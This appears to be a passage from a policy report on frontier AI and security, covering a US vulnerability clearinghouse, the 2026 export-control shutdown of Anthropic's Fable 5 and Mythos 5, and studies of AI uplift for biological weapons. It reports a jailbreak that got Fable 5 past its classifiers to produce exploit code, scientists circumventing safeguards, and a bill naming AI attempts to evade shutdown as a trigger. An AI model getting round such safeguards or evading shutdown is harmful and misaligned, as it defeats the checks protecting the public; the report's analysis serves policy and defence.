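3. Staff decide how urgent it is. CISA and the institute's coordination centre use a decision tree rather than a score, with questions such as whether anyone is already exploiting the flaw and how badly an attack could affect the public.
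4. Reports that qualify become cases in VINCE, the system that CISA already uses for coordinated disclosure. There the program's maker, the finders and the coordinators can discuss the flaw and agree when to publish.
5. Engineers from industry and government help with a fix, and Gold Eagle tells agencies and operators what to patch first.

This order follows CISA's August description, as ExecutiveGov reported it. The coordination centre has handled software flaws since 1988 and VINCE has run since 2020, so only the early parts are untested. According to National Law Review, federally funded centres like Carnegie Mellon's generally may not compete with private industry, which should make companies more willing to trust them with secrets.

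The White House (2026) promises participants less duplicate scanning and a prioritised list of what to fix. Gold Eagle cannot order a company to write or install a patch, so the White House does not promise that the listed problems will be fixed. By late July the government had not published terms for keeping reports confidential, though officials were relying on the 2015 sharing law to protect companies that take part. At launch, officials were still building a way to pass on details without leaks, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Gold's CNN report, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*, says the White House declined to name the participating companies.

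### What specialists doubted

A month after the launch, Cybersecurity Dive asked security specialists about it. Alex Stamos, the security chief at the AI coding company Corridor, saw no need for the government to step in and thought the private sector was doing well. IBM and Red Hat, the Linux Foundation and Chainguard had all started similar projects. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and has worked on vulnerability disclosure for many years, thought a clearinghouse that checked reports, merged duplicates and sent fixes to everyone affected would be valuable. But she doubted that this one had enough staff, saying that the Carnegie Mellon centre lacked the analysts for a programme of this size and that reports could wait for weeks or months.

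Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, thought concern about false reports was "probably a bit outdated", because organisations had become better at telling real flaws from invented ones. Stenberg's experience in November supports Moussouris on this point, at least for unpaid maintainers. Lorenc still thought the government could usefully tell people about a flaw and what they can do about it. Officials know which industries foreign hackers are targeting, which a volunteer who maintains a small program usually does not.

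Moussouris also warned that a central store of unfixed flaws would be a "juicy target". In November hackers got into some systems at the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, a bureau of Treasury. The reported breach did not involve Gold Eagle, but it reflected poorly on the department that houses it. The specialists also questioned Treasury's expertise. Large banks were among the first users of Mythos, which partly explains why Treasury was chosen, but researchers and software makers have worked with CISA and the Carnegie Mellon centre for years.

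She urged Treasury to record a baseline immediately, because otherwise "nobody will ever know if this helped." Officials do not appear to have published a count of the flaws Gold Eagle has received, merged or helped fix. The closest substitute is Glasswing's public ledger, which suggests that handling reports faster will achieve little unless more people write and install patches.

### Guidance on using AI in operational technology

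Defenders can also create new weaknesses by connecting AI to their equipment. In December 2025, CISA, its Australian counterpart and agencies from five other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The guidance advises operators to understand how AI can fail, use it only where the benefit justifies the risk, assign responsibility for it, test it, and make sure people can monitor and override it.

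Under the guidance, a water company that wants a model to forecast demand could send copies of its sensor readings out to the model without giving the model a connection back into the control network. A person would decide whether to act on the forecast. An attacker who took over the model could still use it to give bad advice, but not to open a valve. The agencies also advise against letting language models make safety decisions, and want operators to keep the skills to run the plant without AI.

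That last skill may be weaker than managers think. In a 2026 survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, every industrial security chief who answered expected their plants to keep running if hackers took over the office network, and 62% would rely temporarily on manual controls. Help Net Security reports that engineers were less sure.

### Which sectors have binding rules

The guidance is voluntary, but some sectors already have security rules that apply whether or not an attacker uses AI. In electricity, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation writes standards that US regulators can enforce with fines of more than $1 million per day for each violation. For the more important systems, companies must check for new security patches at least every 35 days. They then have 35 days to install each relevant patch or plan another way to reduce the risk. This allows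 for the difficulty of patching a power station but still requires the owner to address the problem.

| US sector | Main federal security rules | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Enforceable standards for generation and long-distance transmission | Most local distribution networks |
| Nuclear power | Cybersecurity plans as a condition of the licence | Little |
| Banks | Security requirements that federal examiners check | Some of the technology companies that serve banks |
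| Pipelines | Directives that the Transportation Security Administration first issued after the Colonial shutdown | Operators that the agency has not named as critical |
| Hospitals | Protection of electronic patient records | Most equipment that holds no patient records |
| Drinking water | Risk assessments every five years for systems serving more than 3,300 people | Any minimum level of security |
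| Chemical plants | A federal programme that Congress let expire in July 2023 | Most plants since then |
| Food and agriculture | No sector-wide cybersecurity rules | The whole sector |

The government has tried to fill the gap for water systems. In March 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency told states to check cybersecurity during routine inspections of these systems. Three states and two industry groups challenged the instruction in court, and the agency withdrew it that October.

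The EU covers far more with a single law, the NIS2 directive, which sets security duties for medium-sized and large organisations in 18 sectors, including energy, health, drinking water and food. They must manage their risks, including those from suppliers, and send a first warning of a serious incident within 24 hours. For the most important organisations, maximum fines must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Many EU countries missed the October 2024 deadline for writing the directive into national law.

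Such rules do not guarantee quick patches. NIS2 covers IT service management, yet ENISA found that 45% of surveyed providers in that sector took more than three months to patch. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act also puts duties on manufacturers. Since September 2026 they have had to report flaws in their products that attackers are exploiting, which helps customers who could not find those flaws themselves.

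### CISA's capacity

Most American help for operators outside banking goes through CISA, which shrank from about 3,400 employees to about 2,400 during 2025. It also stopped funding a centre that gave free security help to local governments and many public utilities. Stamos would rather restaff the agency and rebuild its relationships with operators than create a new clearinghouse. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, called in August for "ruthless prioritization" of the flaws that matter most, which is sensible for a smaller agency but leaves much of the work undone.

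Geller (2026) noted in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA was also missing when Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force in October. The group's stated job includes coordinating the government's dealings with critical infrastructure organisations, which is much of what CISA was set up to do.

In August, Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit, proposed making AI the seventeenth critical sector, covering frontier models, data centres and chips, with CISA in charge of its cybersecurity. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) reports the group's argument that an attack on a few widely used models could spread to many sectors at once. Designation can bring free security software, threat intelligence and help after an attack. Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, expects departments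 to fight over who would lead. The plan could also leave less help for existing sectors, since a designation influences how agencies divide limited resources, and AI companies can afford security staff that a rural hospital cannot.

### Small utilities

The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, and roughly nine in ten serve 10,000 people or fewer. Many have no full-time cybersecurity employee. Even if the June order gives such a utility access to a covered frontier model, its staff would have to run it, read its findings and decide whether to shut down a pump. The model could also find flaws in a supplier's software that the utility has no right or ability to change. Gold Eagle has the same limit. Claroty, which sells security products for industrial equipment, points out that operators would still need to work out which of their machines matter most.

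Help is more useful to these utilities when it comes with people to carry it out. CISA scans their internet-facing systems for free, and since 2024 volunteers organised through the hacker conference DEF CON have worked directly with small water utilities. In October 2026 Anthropic recruited eleven companies to bring Claude to defenders of operational technology, according to *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026). A specialist firm could use Claude on behalf of dozens of small plants that could never use it alone, but someone would have to pay the firm, and neither the utilities nor CISA have much money to spare.

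## The case for direct government control over who may use a model

Hospitals and utilities can take months to fix a software flaw, but within a day a company can give millions of people access to a model that exploits such flaws. Some people in government therefore want officials to be able to immediately stop the release of the strongest models, or to decide who may use them. They see a model that can break into a power company as a kind of weapon, even if it also has legitimate uses. The United States already restricts exports of some civilian products with military uses, such as sensors and lasers, and the Congressional Research Service compares covered frontier models to these products.

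Much of the argument for direct control is that the government needs to be able to act quickly. A hacker who has used a model to build a working attack still has the attack after the company withdraws the model, so a power that takes months to use would often come too late. Officials may also know from secret intelligence which foreign groups are trying to misuse a model. The company has a commercial reason to believe that a weakness in its safeguards is minor.

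Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, came closest to proposing a full licensing system. On 6 May 2026 he suggested that companies should release future models only after the models had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). Drug companies must run trials and get approval before they can sell a medicine. Tech Policy Press reports that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, played down his comments inside the administration, and that David Sacks feared even voluntary reviews might one day become mandatory. Trump's order of 2 June left the reviews voluntary. Ten days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed a licence requirement on two models from one company.

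### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous-looking requests. Before the launch, American and British government testers and private groups had spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat these safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*. None found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden tasks.

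Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing, then found a narrower way around Fable 5's safeguards. Using it, they got the model to produce information about software flaws and, in one case, code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon reported this to Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also raised the matter with White House officials during a call about something else, according to two sources cited by Fortune (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, later told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks (S&P Global (2026)).

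The administration and Anthropic give different accounts of 12 June. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official describes hours of failed attempts to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source says the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Dario Amodei to fix the problem or pull the model, and that Amodei refused.

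Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no reasons, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so that night it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans, to whom the order did not apply.

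Anthropic argued that the danger was small. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same flaws, and that every model the company tested, including one of its smallest, could write the same demonstration code. But Sacks described the jailbreak as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". Kessler pointed to CAISI as the body that assesses such risks, but outsiders have mostly had to judge this risk from Anthropic's account.

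### The partial opening and the settlement

On 26 June Lutnick allowed more than 100 American institutions to use Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) describes a list, Annex A, of companies and government agencies whose foreign employees could also use the model. Anthropic's own foreign employees regained access too. Fable 5 stayed closed to everyone for a few more days, even though it had more safeguards than Mythos 5. This makes sense if officials cared most about who the users were, because they had approved everyone on the list, while anyone could sign up for Fable 5.

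Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless programming requests. Anthropic also reports that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers had a high opinion of the safeguards in place when Commerce imposed the controls.

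Lutnick's letter of 30 June records three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for releases, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic published a more detailed list, part of which continued work it was already doing:

- It would give officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff helping the testers.
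- It would quickly tell the government about serious jailbreaks and misuse, share threat reports before publishing them, and take part in the clearinghouse for software flaws.
- It would set aside staff and computing power for joint research.
- It would work with the government and other developers toward a shared voluntary standard.

Commerce kept the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and gives no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. The law firm had an interest in the matter because it represented an Anthropic customer that sued over the order.

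### Requests to other companies and about other users

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to partners the government approved. A source attributed the request to the model's "Mythos-like" hacking ability. OpenAI agreed and first released the model to about 20 organisations the next day, but Sam Altman told employees that the arrangement was "not our preferred long term model".

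CAISI then did more testing, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July the company announced that it would release GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July. A White House official denied that the government had cleared the launch: "No such permission is required or granted" (Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026)).

Officials have also tried to influence which foreign organisations get models. Semafor reported that they worried about an early Mythos partner with links to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold models from British testers until it was sure American systems were secure, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). British testers had helped examine Fable 5 before its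 launch, so a lasting restriction would remove an outside check on the models as well as a possible route for leaks.

### How export control law works

Commerce's powers come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the regulations under it. They cover goods, software and "technology", which roughly means the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. If an American company shows controlled technology to a foreign engineer in California, the law treats this as an export to the engineer's home country, known as a "deemed export". This rule does not apply to permanent residents of the United States.

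Commerce normally publishes its controls, but it can send a company a private "is informed" letter that imposes a licence requirement immediately. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that officials have often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers who might be helping to develop weapons of mass destruction. The Anthropic letter instead applied to every foreign person in every country.

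Lutnick cited two legal powers. One lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking skills give some factual basis for using the second power, but finds no precedent for using it to restrict foreigners everywhere.

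Four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process they believe the statute requires (Representative Liccardo's office, 2026). Kessler told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to. If Anthropic had applied for an ordinary licence, the State, Defense and Energy departments would have had a say.

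### Whether using a model over the internet is an export

When a customer in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question, a computer in the United States runs the model and sends back an answer. The customer never receives the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that whether Anthropic has exported anything depends on what the government is trying to control.

| What the government might control | How well it fits export law | Whom the control would affect |
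|---|---|---|
| The model's weights, the numbers that make it work | Best, because the weights are the technology itself | Mainly foreign employees who can reach them, since customers never receive them |
| Dangerous answers | Arguable, if an answer contains information needed to build or use a controlled item, such as some hacking tools | Foreign customers who receive such answers |
| Any use of the model | Worst, because Commerce has long treated online software as a service and not an export | Every foreign user |

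The June letter covered any use of the two models. But in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had told companies that letting foreigners use software in the cloud is not an export if they do not receive the underlying technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that, under a 2016 rule, potential access to technology does not count as receiving it. In January 2026 the House also passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to remote use. This suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover such use, though Congress sometimes writes a law to confirm a power that an agency already claims.

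The government's best answer is probably distillation. A foreign company can send a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, so it may acquire some of the technology without seeing the weights. Harvard Law Review doubts that this is enough, because engineers can also work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code, yet the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner the finished program inside the United States as a deemed export.

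No court has settled the question. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned (Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*). Commerce's November 2026 rule on remote access also leaves it open. The rule restricts advanced chips for data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies, and it removed a Biden-era control on model weights that Trump's officials had never enforced (Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026)). Unless Commerce writes a rule for models, another shutdown would probably depend on another private letter. If the danger were biological, Commerce could argue that the model helped people develop weapons of mass destruction, which is closer to the usual purpose of these letters, but it would still have to show that using the model was an export.

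### When officials choose the customers

Suppose two companies sell security services to hospitals, and officials approve only one of them to use a new model. That company gets a few weeks to find flaws its competitor cannot find, and can tell hospitals so. The competitor may not know whether officials rejected it or overlooked it. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* notes that OpenAI did not name its approved organisations or describe what kinds they were. The competitor might therefore not even know that its rival had been approved.

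In American law, due process generally requires the government to give people notice and a chance to respond before it takes away their liberty or property. A company that had only hoped to buy a model might struggle to show that it had lost either. Anthropic's existing customers had a stronger complaint because they had paid for a service and built products on it, but they too had no hearing and no formal part in the talks that decided when they would get it back.

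Developers also gain or lose from these decisions. With Fable 5 gone, customers had a reason to try models from OpenAI or China. Five Democratic senators wrote that the share price of one Chinese lab, already on a US export blacklist, roughly doubled after the suspension (Senator Gillibrand's office (2026)). The original warning also came from a company with its own business interests in AI. War on the Rocks argues that even if the government's technical case was sound, officials needed a standard way to evaluate it and should not have had to take one technology company's word over another's.

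### Criticisms and the government's replies

Critics complain most about the lack of published standards. The Cato Institute (2026) observes that no one knows what made these models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough, and thinks the administration may have created an "FDA for AI" in practice. Drug companies, by contrast, know which trials they have to run. The senators asked how officials would tell an isolated jailbreak from a fixable weakness or an unacceptable danger, and how a company could present evidence or appeal. By September, more than two dozen advocates from the left and right had asked the administration to publish its testing framework, and the non-profit Protect Democracy had sued for records (IAPP).

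The suspicion of favouritism comes largely from an earlier dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The Pentagon wanted to use the company's models for "any lawful purpose", and Anthropic sought exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. In early March the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, according to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026). In June Anthropic was still fighting the label in federal courts in Washington and California. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly welcomed the export controls, although Sacks denied that they were connected to the dispute.

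Officials also restricted OpenAI's model within two weeks, which is evidence against pure favouritism. But they did so by request before the launch, and OpenAI never had to withdraw a product from its customers. This difference could reflect politics, or only that Anthropic had already released its model when the warning came.

For two weeks, the ban also took Mythos 5 away from the Glasswing partners the model was meant to help, who were using it to find flaws in their own systems. Freifeld (2026) reported for Reuters that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. William Reinsch, a former head of American export controls, warns in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that strict controls push buyers toward foreign alternatives, as happened with satellites and encryption. He also thinks loose controls let dangerous technology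 reach China and Russia, and that technical fixes never last, so he sees no clear right answer.

Officials reply that they acted reluctantly. One called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*. A Commerce spokesman stressed that it took only two weeks to reopen Mythos 5. Théodore Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, allows in *The Anthropic episode* that the order may have reflected a legitimate security concern, though it was possibly a disproportionate response. Anthropic had also spent months publicly warning how dangerous Mythos was, so officials had some reason to take a report of weak safeguards seriously.

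These replies justify acting quickly better than they justify acting without a procedure. The government could suspend a model first and then, within days, give its reasons and let the company answer them before an independent official or a judge. The quick settlement is also weaker evidence than it seems. Whether or not the government was right, Anthropic had strong reasons to settle, because it was losing the use of its best products while preparing to go public.

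### A voluntary system with a licence power behind it

Because Trump's June order did not change export controls, Commerce could require a licence without contradicting the order. According to S&P Global, Kessler warned Congress that his bureau could also restrict models from companies that stay outside the order's voluntary path, and said the companies now understood this. A company deciding whether to refuse a government request has to consider both that warning and the White House's assurance that no permission is required.

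This threat's influence on OpenAI is harder to judge. According to Axios, the company had begun showing GPT-5.6 to officials before the Anthropic shutdown, and it might have agreed to a limited release anyway. Still, it accepted the limited release, which it openly disliked, two weeks after a competitor lost its best models overnight.

Anthropic's case is clearer, because the company had taken part in voluntary testing and still had to withdraw its models three days after launch. Developers have less reason to submit models for testing if a favourable result gives them no protection afterwards. Officials should be able to act on a danger that testers missed, but they could promise to show the developer the new evidence. The system is voluntary in that a company needs no permit to launch a model, but officials can still force it to withdraw the model.

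This pressure works mainly on companies that keep their models on their own servers. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the state cannot retrieve the copies by sending a letter. A state that relied on this power would have more control over developers that already monitor their users than over those that cannot.

### Proposals to put the power into law

Some who objected to the June order want a statute to give the government a similar power. Anthropic's June proposal included such powers, and in October the company told California's governor that officials should be able to ask a court to block a model that posed a serious risk (CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI*). In September, a bipartisan group of senators discussed a version that would let the government block a release and let the company challenge the decision in federal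 court, but the proposal has not advanced since.

A House bill from July, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Homeland Security secretary, after consulting the Director of National Intelligence and the commerce secretary, order a company to shut down or slow a model. Representative Lieu's office gives possible triggers that include at least 10 deaths, $100 million in economic damage, or an AI system's attempts to evade shutdown. People who see a model as a weapon would want the government to act before deaths or damage occur, and a jailbreak like Amazon's might not qualify as a trigger. Anthropic opposes requirements to build switches that turn off whole models, and would rather disable a particular AI agent or cut off a customer.

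On 30 November Amodei went further and asked for the government to have the power to temporarily halt the development of dangerous models, The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports. June's controls could not have done that because they restricted only foreigners' access, so Anthropic's American staff could keep working on the models.

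## How much AI helps in making a biological weapon

Whether a government needs the power to halt a model depends partly on how much the model adds to what an attacker could already do. Researchers have studied this for biological weapons since 2023. People with little training now do far better on written and computer-based tasks when they use AI. But in the only large laboratory trial so far, they did about as well without AI as with it.

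An uplift study gives the same task to two groups. One group may use the internet, and the other may use the internet and AI. Researchers often express the difference as a ratio:

uplift = share who succeed with AI ÷ share who succeed with the internet alone

A ratio of 1 means that AI made no difference, and a ratio of 2 means that it doubled the success rate. The ratio can mislead because AI that raised success from 1% to 4% would have the same ratio, 4, as AI that raised it from 20% to 80%, though the second would worry officials much more.

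Most studies collect written answers, which are cheaper and safer to study than laboratory work. But laboratory work also requires tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and find hard to put into words. For example, someone could correctly describe in an exam how to keep samples free of contamination and recognize unhealthy cells by eye, but be unable to do either. Mistakes also do more damage in the laboratory, where one can ruin days of work and leave no sign of which step went wrong.

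### Written and computer tasks

In January 2024, OpenAI and the think tank RAND each published a study of models from 2023 that found no statistically significant uplift, meaning that chance could explain the differences they saw. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares such studies, lists another null result from 2024, Anthropic's trial of its Claude 3 model with 30 experts.

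Later studies found that AI helped more. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that people without expertise were almost five times as likely to write a feasible laboratory plan with AI as with the internet alone. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based biology problems and found that those with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it.

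| Study | Participants | Task | Difference AI made |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 12 small teams | Plan an attack on paper over seven weeks | No significant difference in how workable the plans were |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students | Answer questions about each stage of making a weapon | Gains of 0.88 (biologists) and 0.25 (students) on a 10-point scale, neither significant |
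| Anthropic, 2024 | 30 experts | Questions on several kinds of weapon | No significant difference |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Very small groups | Plan how to acquire a biological weapon | Scores 2.53 times as high with Claude Opus 4, and 1.70 times with Claude Sonnet 4 |
| UK AI Security Institute, 2025 | People without expertise | Write a laboratory plan | Almost five times as likely to write a feasible one |
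| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 57 novices | Solve biology problems on a computer | 4.16 times as accurate |

The studies' tasks and scoring differ too much to plot the results as a single trend. Still, models improved a great deal between the first study and the last, and the companies responded. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic's 2025 trial contributed to its decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards.

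In their own study, ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered most of the written questions, and 47 people with scientific backgrounds and some programming experience did longer computer tasks, usually one each. The team also had scores on four of the tests from experts who had used the internet but not AI, and novices with AI beat those experts on three.

AI help does not make a novice equal to a virologist, since the experts were limited to 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often scored higher alone than the novices using them, so the novices were sometimes making good answers worse. A more practised user would presumably get more out of the same model, so the measured uplift could understate what is possible. Nearly 90% of the participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information out of the models despite the safeguards of the time.

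### Tests against expert virologists

Zhang and colleagues used several existing tests, including the Virology Capabilities Test, which Jasper Götting and colleagues published in 2025. Virologists wrote its questions about problems in real experiments, and many of the questions include images. The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection's report on its own model.

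Each question lists several statements, and a model or person gets credit only by picking out all the true ones. With five statements, random guessing would succeed about once in 32 tries. Virologists answering questions in their own specialities, with internet access, got about 22% right. The best model in 2025 outperformed 94% of them.

Newer models score higher still. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports a score of 58%. The recent models Opus 5 and Mythos 5, which preceded it, scored 55% and 59% on the same version of the test. Opus 5 scored higher than Mythos 5 on an older version, so the gaps among the three mean little. Either progress on this kind of question has slowed or the test no longer separates the best models well.

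If an AI system answers troubleshooting questions better than a specialist, it could replace the experienced colleague a novice would otherwise have to ask. But the novice would still have to notice that something has gone wrong and describe it accurately, whereas in each test question an expert has already described the problem.

### A trial in a real laboratory

The best evidence on laboratory work comes from Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little or no laboratory experience, who worked there for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their tasks together resembled making a virus from a known genetic sequence, and the virus they made was harmless.

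The study randomly assigned 77 participants to have access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to have access to the internet alone. Nobody taught the participants the techniques, and they had to work out what to do and choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The models ran without safety classifiers, much like the versions that CAISI often tests. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

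Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the group that had the internet but no AI. The AI group's completion rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, but with only nine finishers, the data are consistent with ratios from 0.24 to 2.62.

When Hong and colleagues chose the size of the trial, they assumed that about 40% of the AI group and 19% of the internet group would finish. Specialists and experienced forecasters they surveyed predicted 27% and 12%. Because so few people actually finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

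The trial also measured partial progress. AI seemed to help most with growing cells. About 69% of the AI group managed it, against 55% of the others, and they did it about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis. For the core tasks together, the top of the range was 2.35, which would mean that roughly 15 novices in 100 finish those tasks with AI instead of 7.

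The effect was small partly because models often gave participants wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows what a technique should look like. By the end, participants with AI thought it less helpful than they had in the second week, while those without it had become more convinced that it would have helped them.

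An attacker would have a harder task than the participants in some ways and an easier one in others. Active Site supplied the laboratory and the materials, and it divided the work into separate tasks, so nobody had to complete a whole project. But the participants worked alone for about 156 hours and could not study at home. An attacker could take a year, recruit a friend with a biology degree, or practise using the models for longer than the four hours of training that Active Site provided.

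### What the developers report

AI companies also test their own models for biological danger. Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model crosses the first if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known biological or chemical weapon. It crosses the second if it could replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as past the first threshold, though it says it cannot be fully confident that it is. It judges that the model has not reached the second.

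Much of the second judgment rests on expert opinion. Specialists worked through catastrophic scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 (no more than a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (the insight of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median was 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time. Of the three chemists whose scores Anthropic describes, two thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and one gave it 0. Such disagreement makes it hard to say precisely where a model near a threshold falls.

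Anthropic also ran an exercise on defending a crop against an engineered disease. Five biologists with doctorates, two of them plant disease specialists, each spent 16 hours working with someone skilled at using AI. Independent graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the others, which suggests that AI can make up for much of the difference in expertise between fields. However, all five were trained biologists, and the exercise produced only written plans.

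The faults Anthropic found in the model would matter most to a beginner. The model's plans were too optimistic, it sometimes presented guesses as firm figures, and some of its estimates were wrong by a factor of ten. Expert users tended to catch these errors, while people who did not know how to question the model carried them forward. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, similarly argues that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

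Models keep getting better on these measures. Laboratory plans that people wrote with Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for plans written with an earlier model, Opus 4.6, according to *Section 2*, a summary of the Mythos Preview system card. None of the plans was complete. In June, Anthropic (2026) said it was much less clear than before that its newest model, Mythos 5, fell short of the threshold for new weapons. It thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

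The November card for Mythos 5.2 again put the model below that threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes the card's results from a similar exercise on viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that teams would have needed 15 working days without the model to match what they did in 16 hours with it, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5. But no report has ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The exercise had no group working without AI, so the time saved is only the graders' estimate. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's conclusion but complains that nobody knows what score would have changed it, and he doubts that this kind of test will detect a sudden jump in ability before it matters.

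Other companies use their own thresholds. In July 2025 OpenAI began treating a new product, ChatGPT agent, as highly capable in biology. It did so as a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm. In November 2025 Google found that Gemini 3 Pro gave accurate and sometimes usable information, but generally not enough to significantly help attackers with low or medium resources. The two companies may have disagreed more about how cautious to be than about what the models could do. No outside body sets a common threshold.

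Companies also see some of what people do with their models after release. Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes working scientists who got around its safeguards. Anthropic did not claim that the scientists intended harm, and did not treat their cases as evidence that Claude was contributing to an imminent biological threat.

### Viruses designed by AI

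The evidence on biological design tools is thinner, but in September 2025 Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported using AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They built about 300 of the designs, and 16 produced working viruses. Some grew faster than the natural virus they were based on. Doctors might one day use such viruses against infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

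The experiment showed that AI can write a whole working genome, which sceptics could reasonably have doubted before, but it did not show that the same tool could design a virus dangerous to people. The viruses in the experiment are harmless to humans and have very short genomes, and the training data excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. A human virus would also have to enter human cells, survive the immune system and spread between people, and these abilities are much harder to predict from a sequence.

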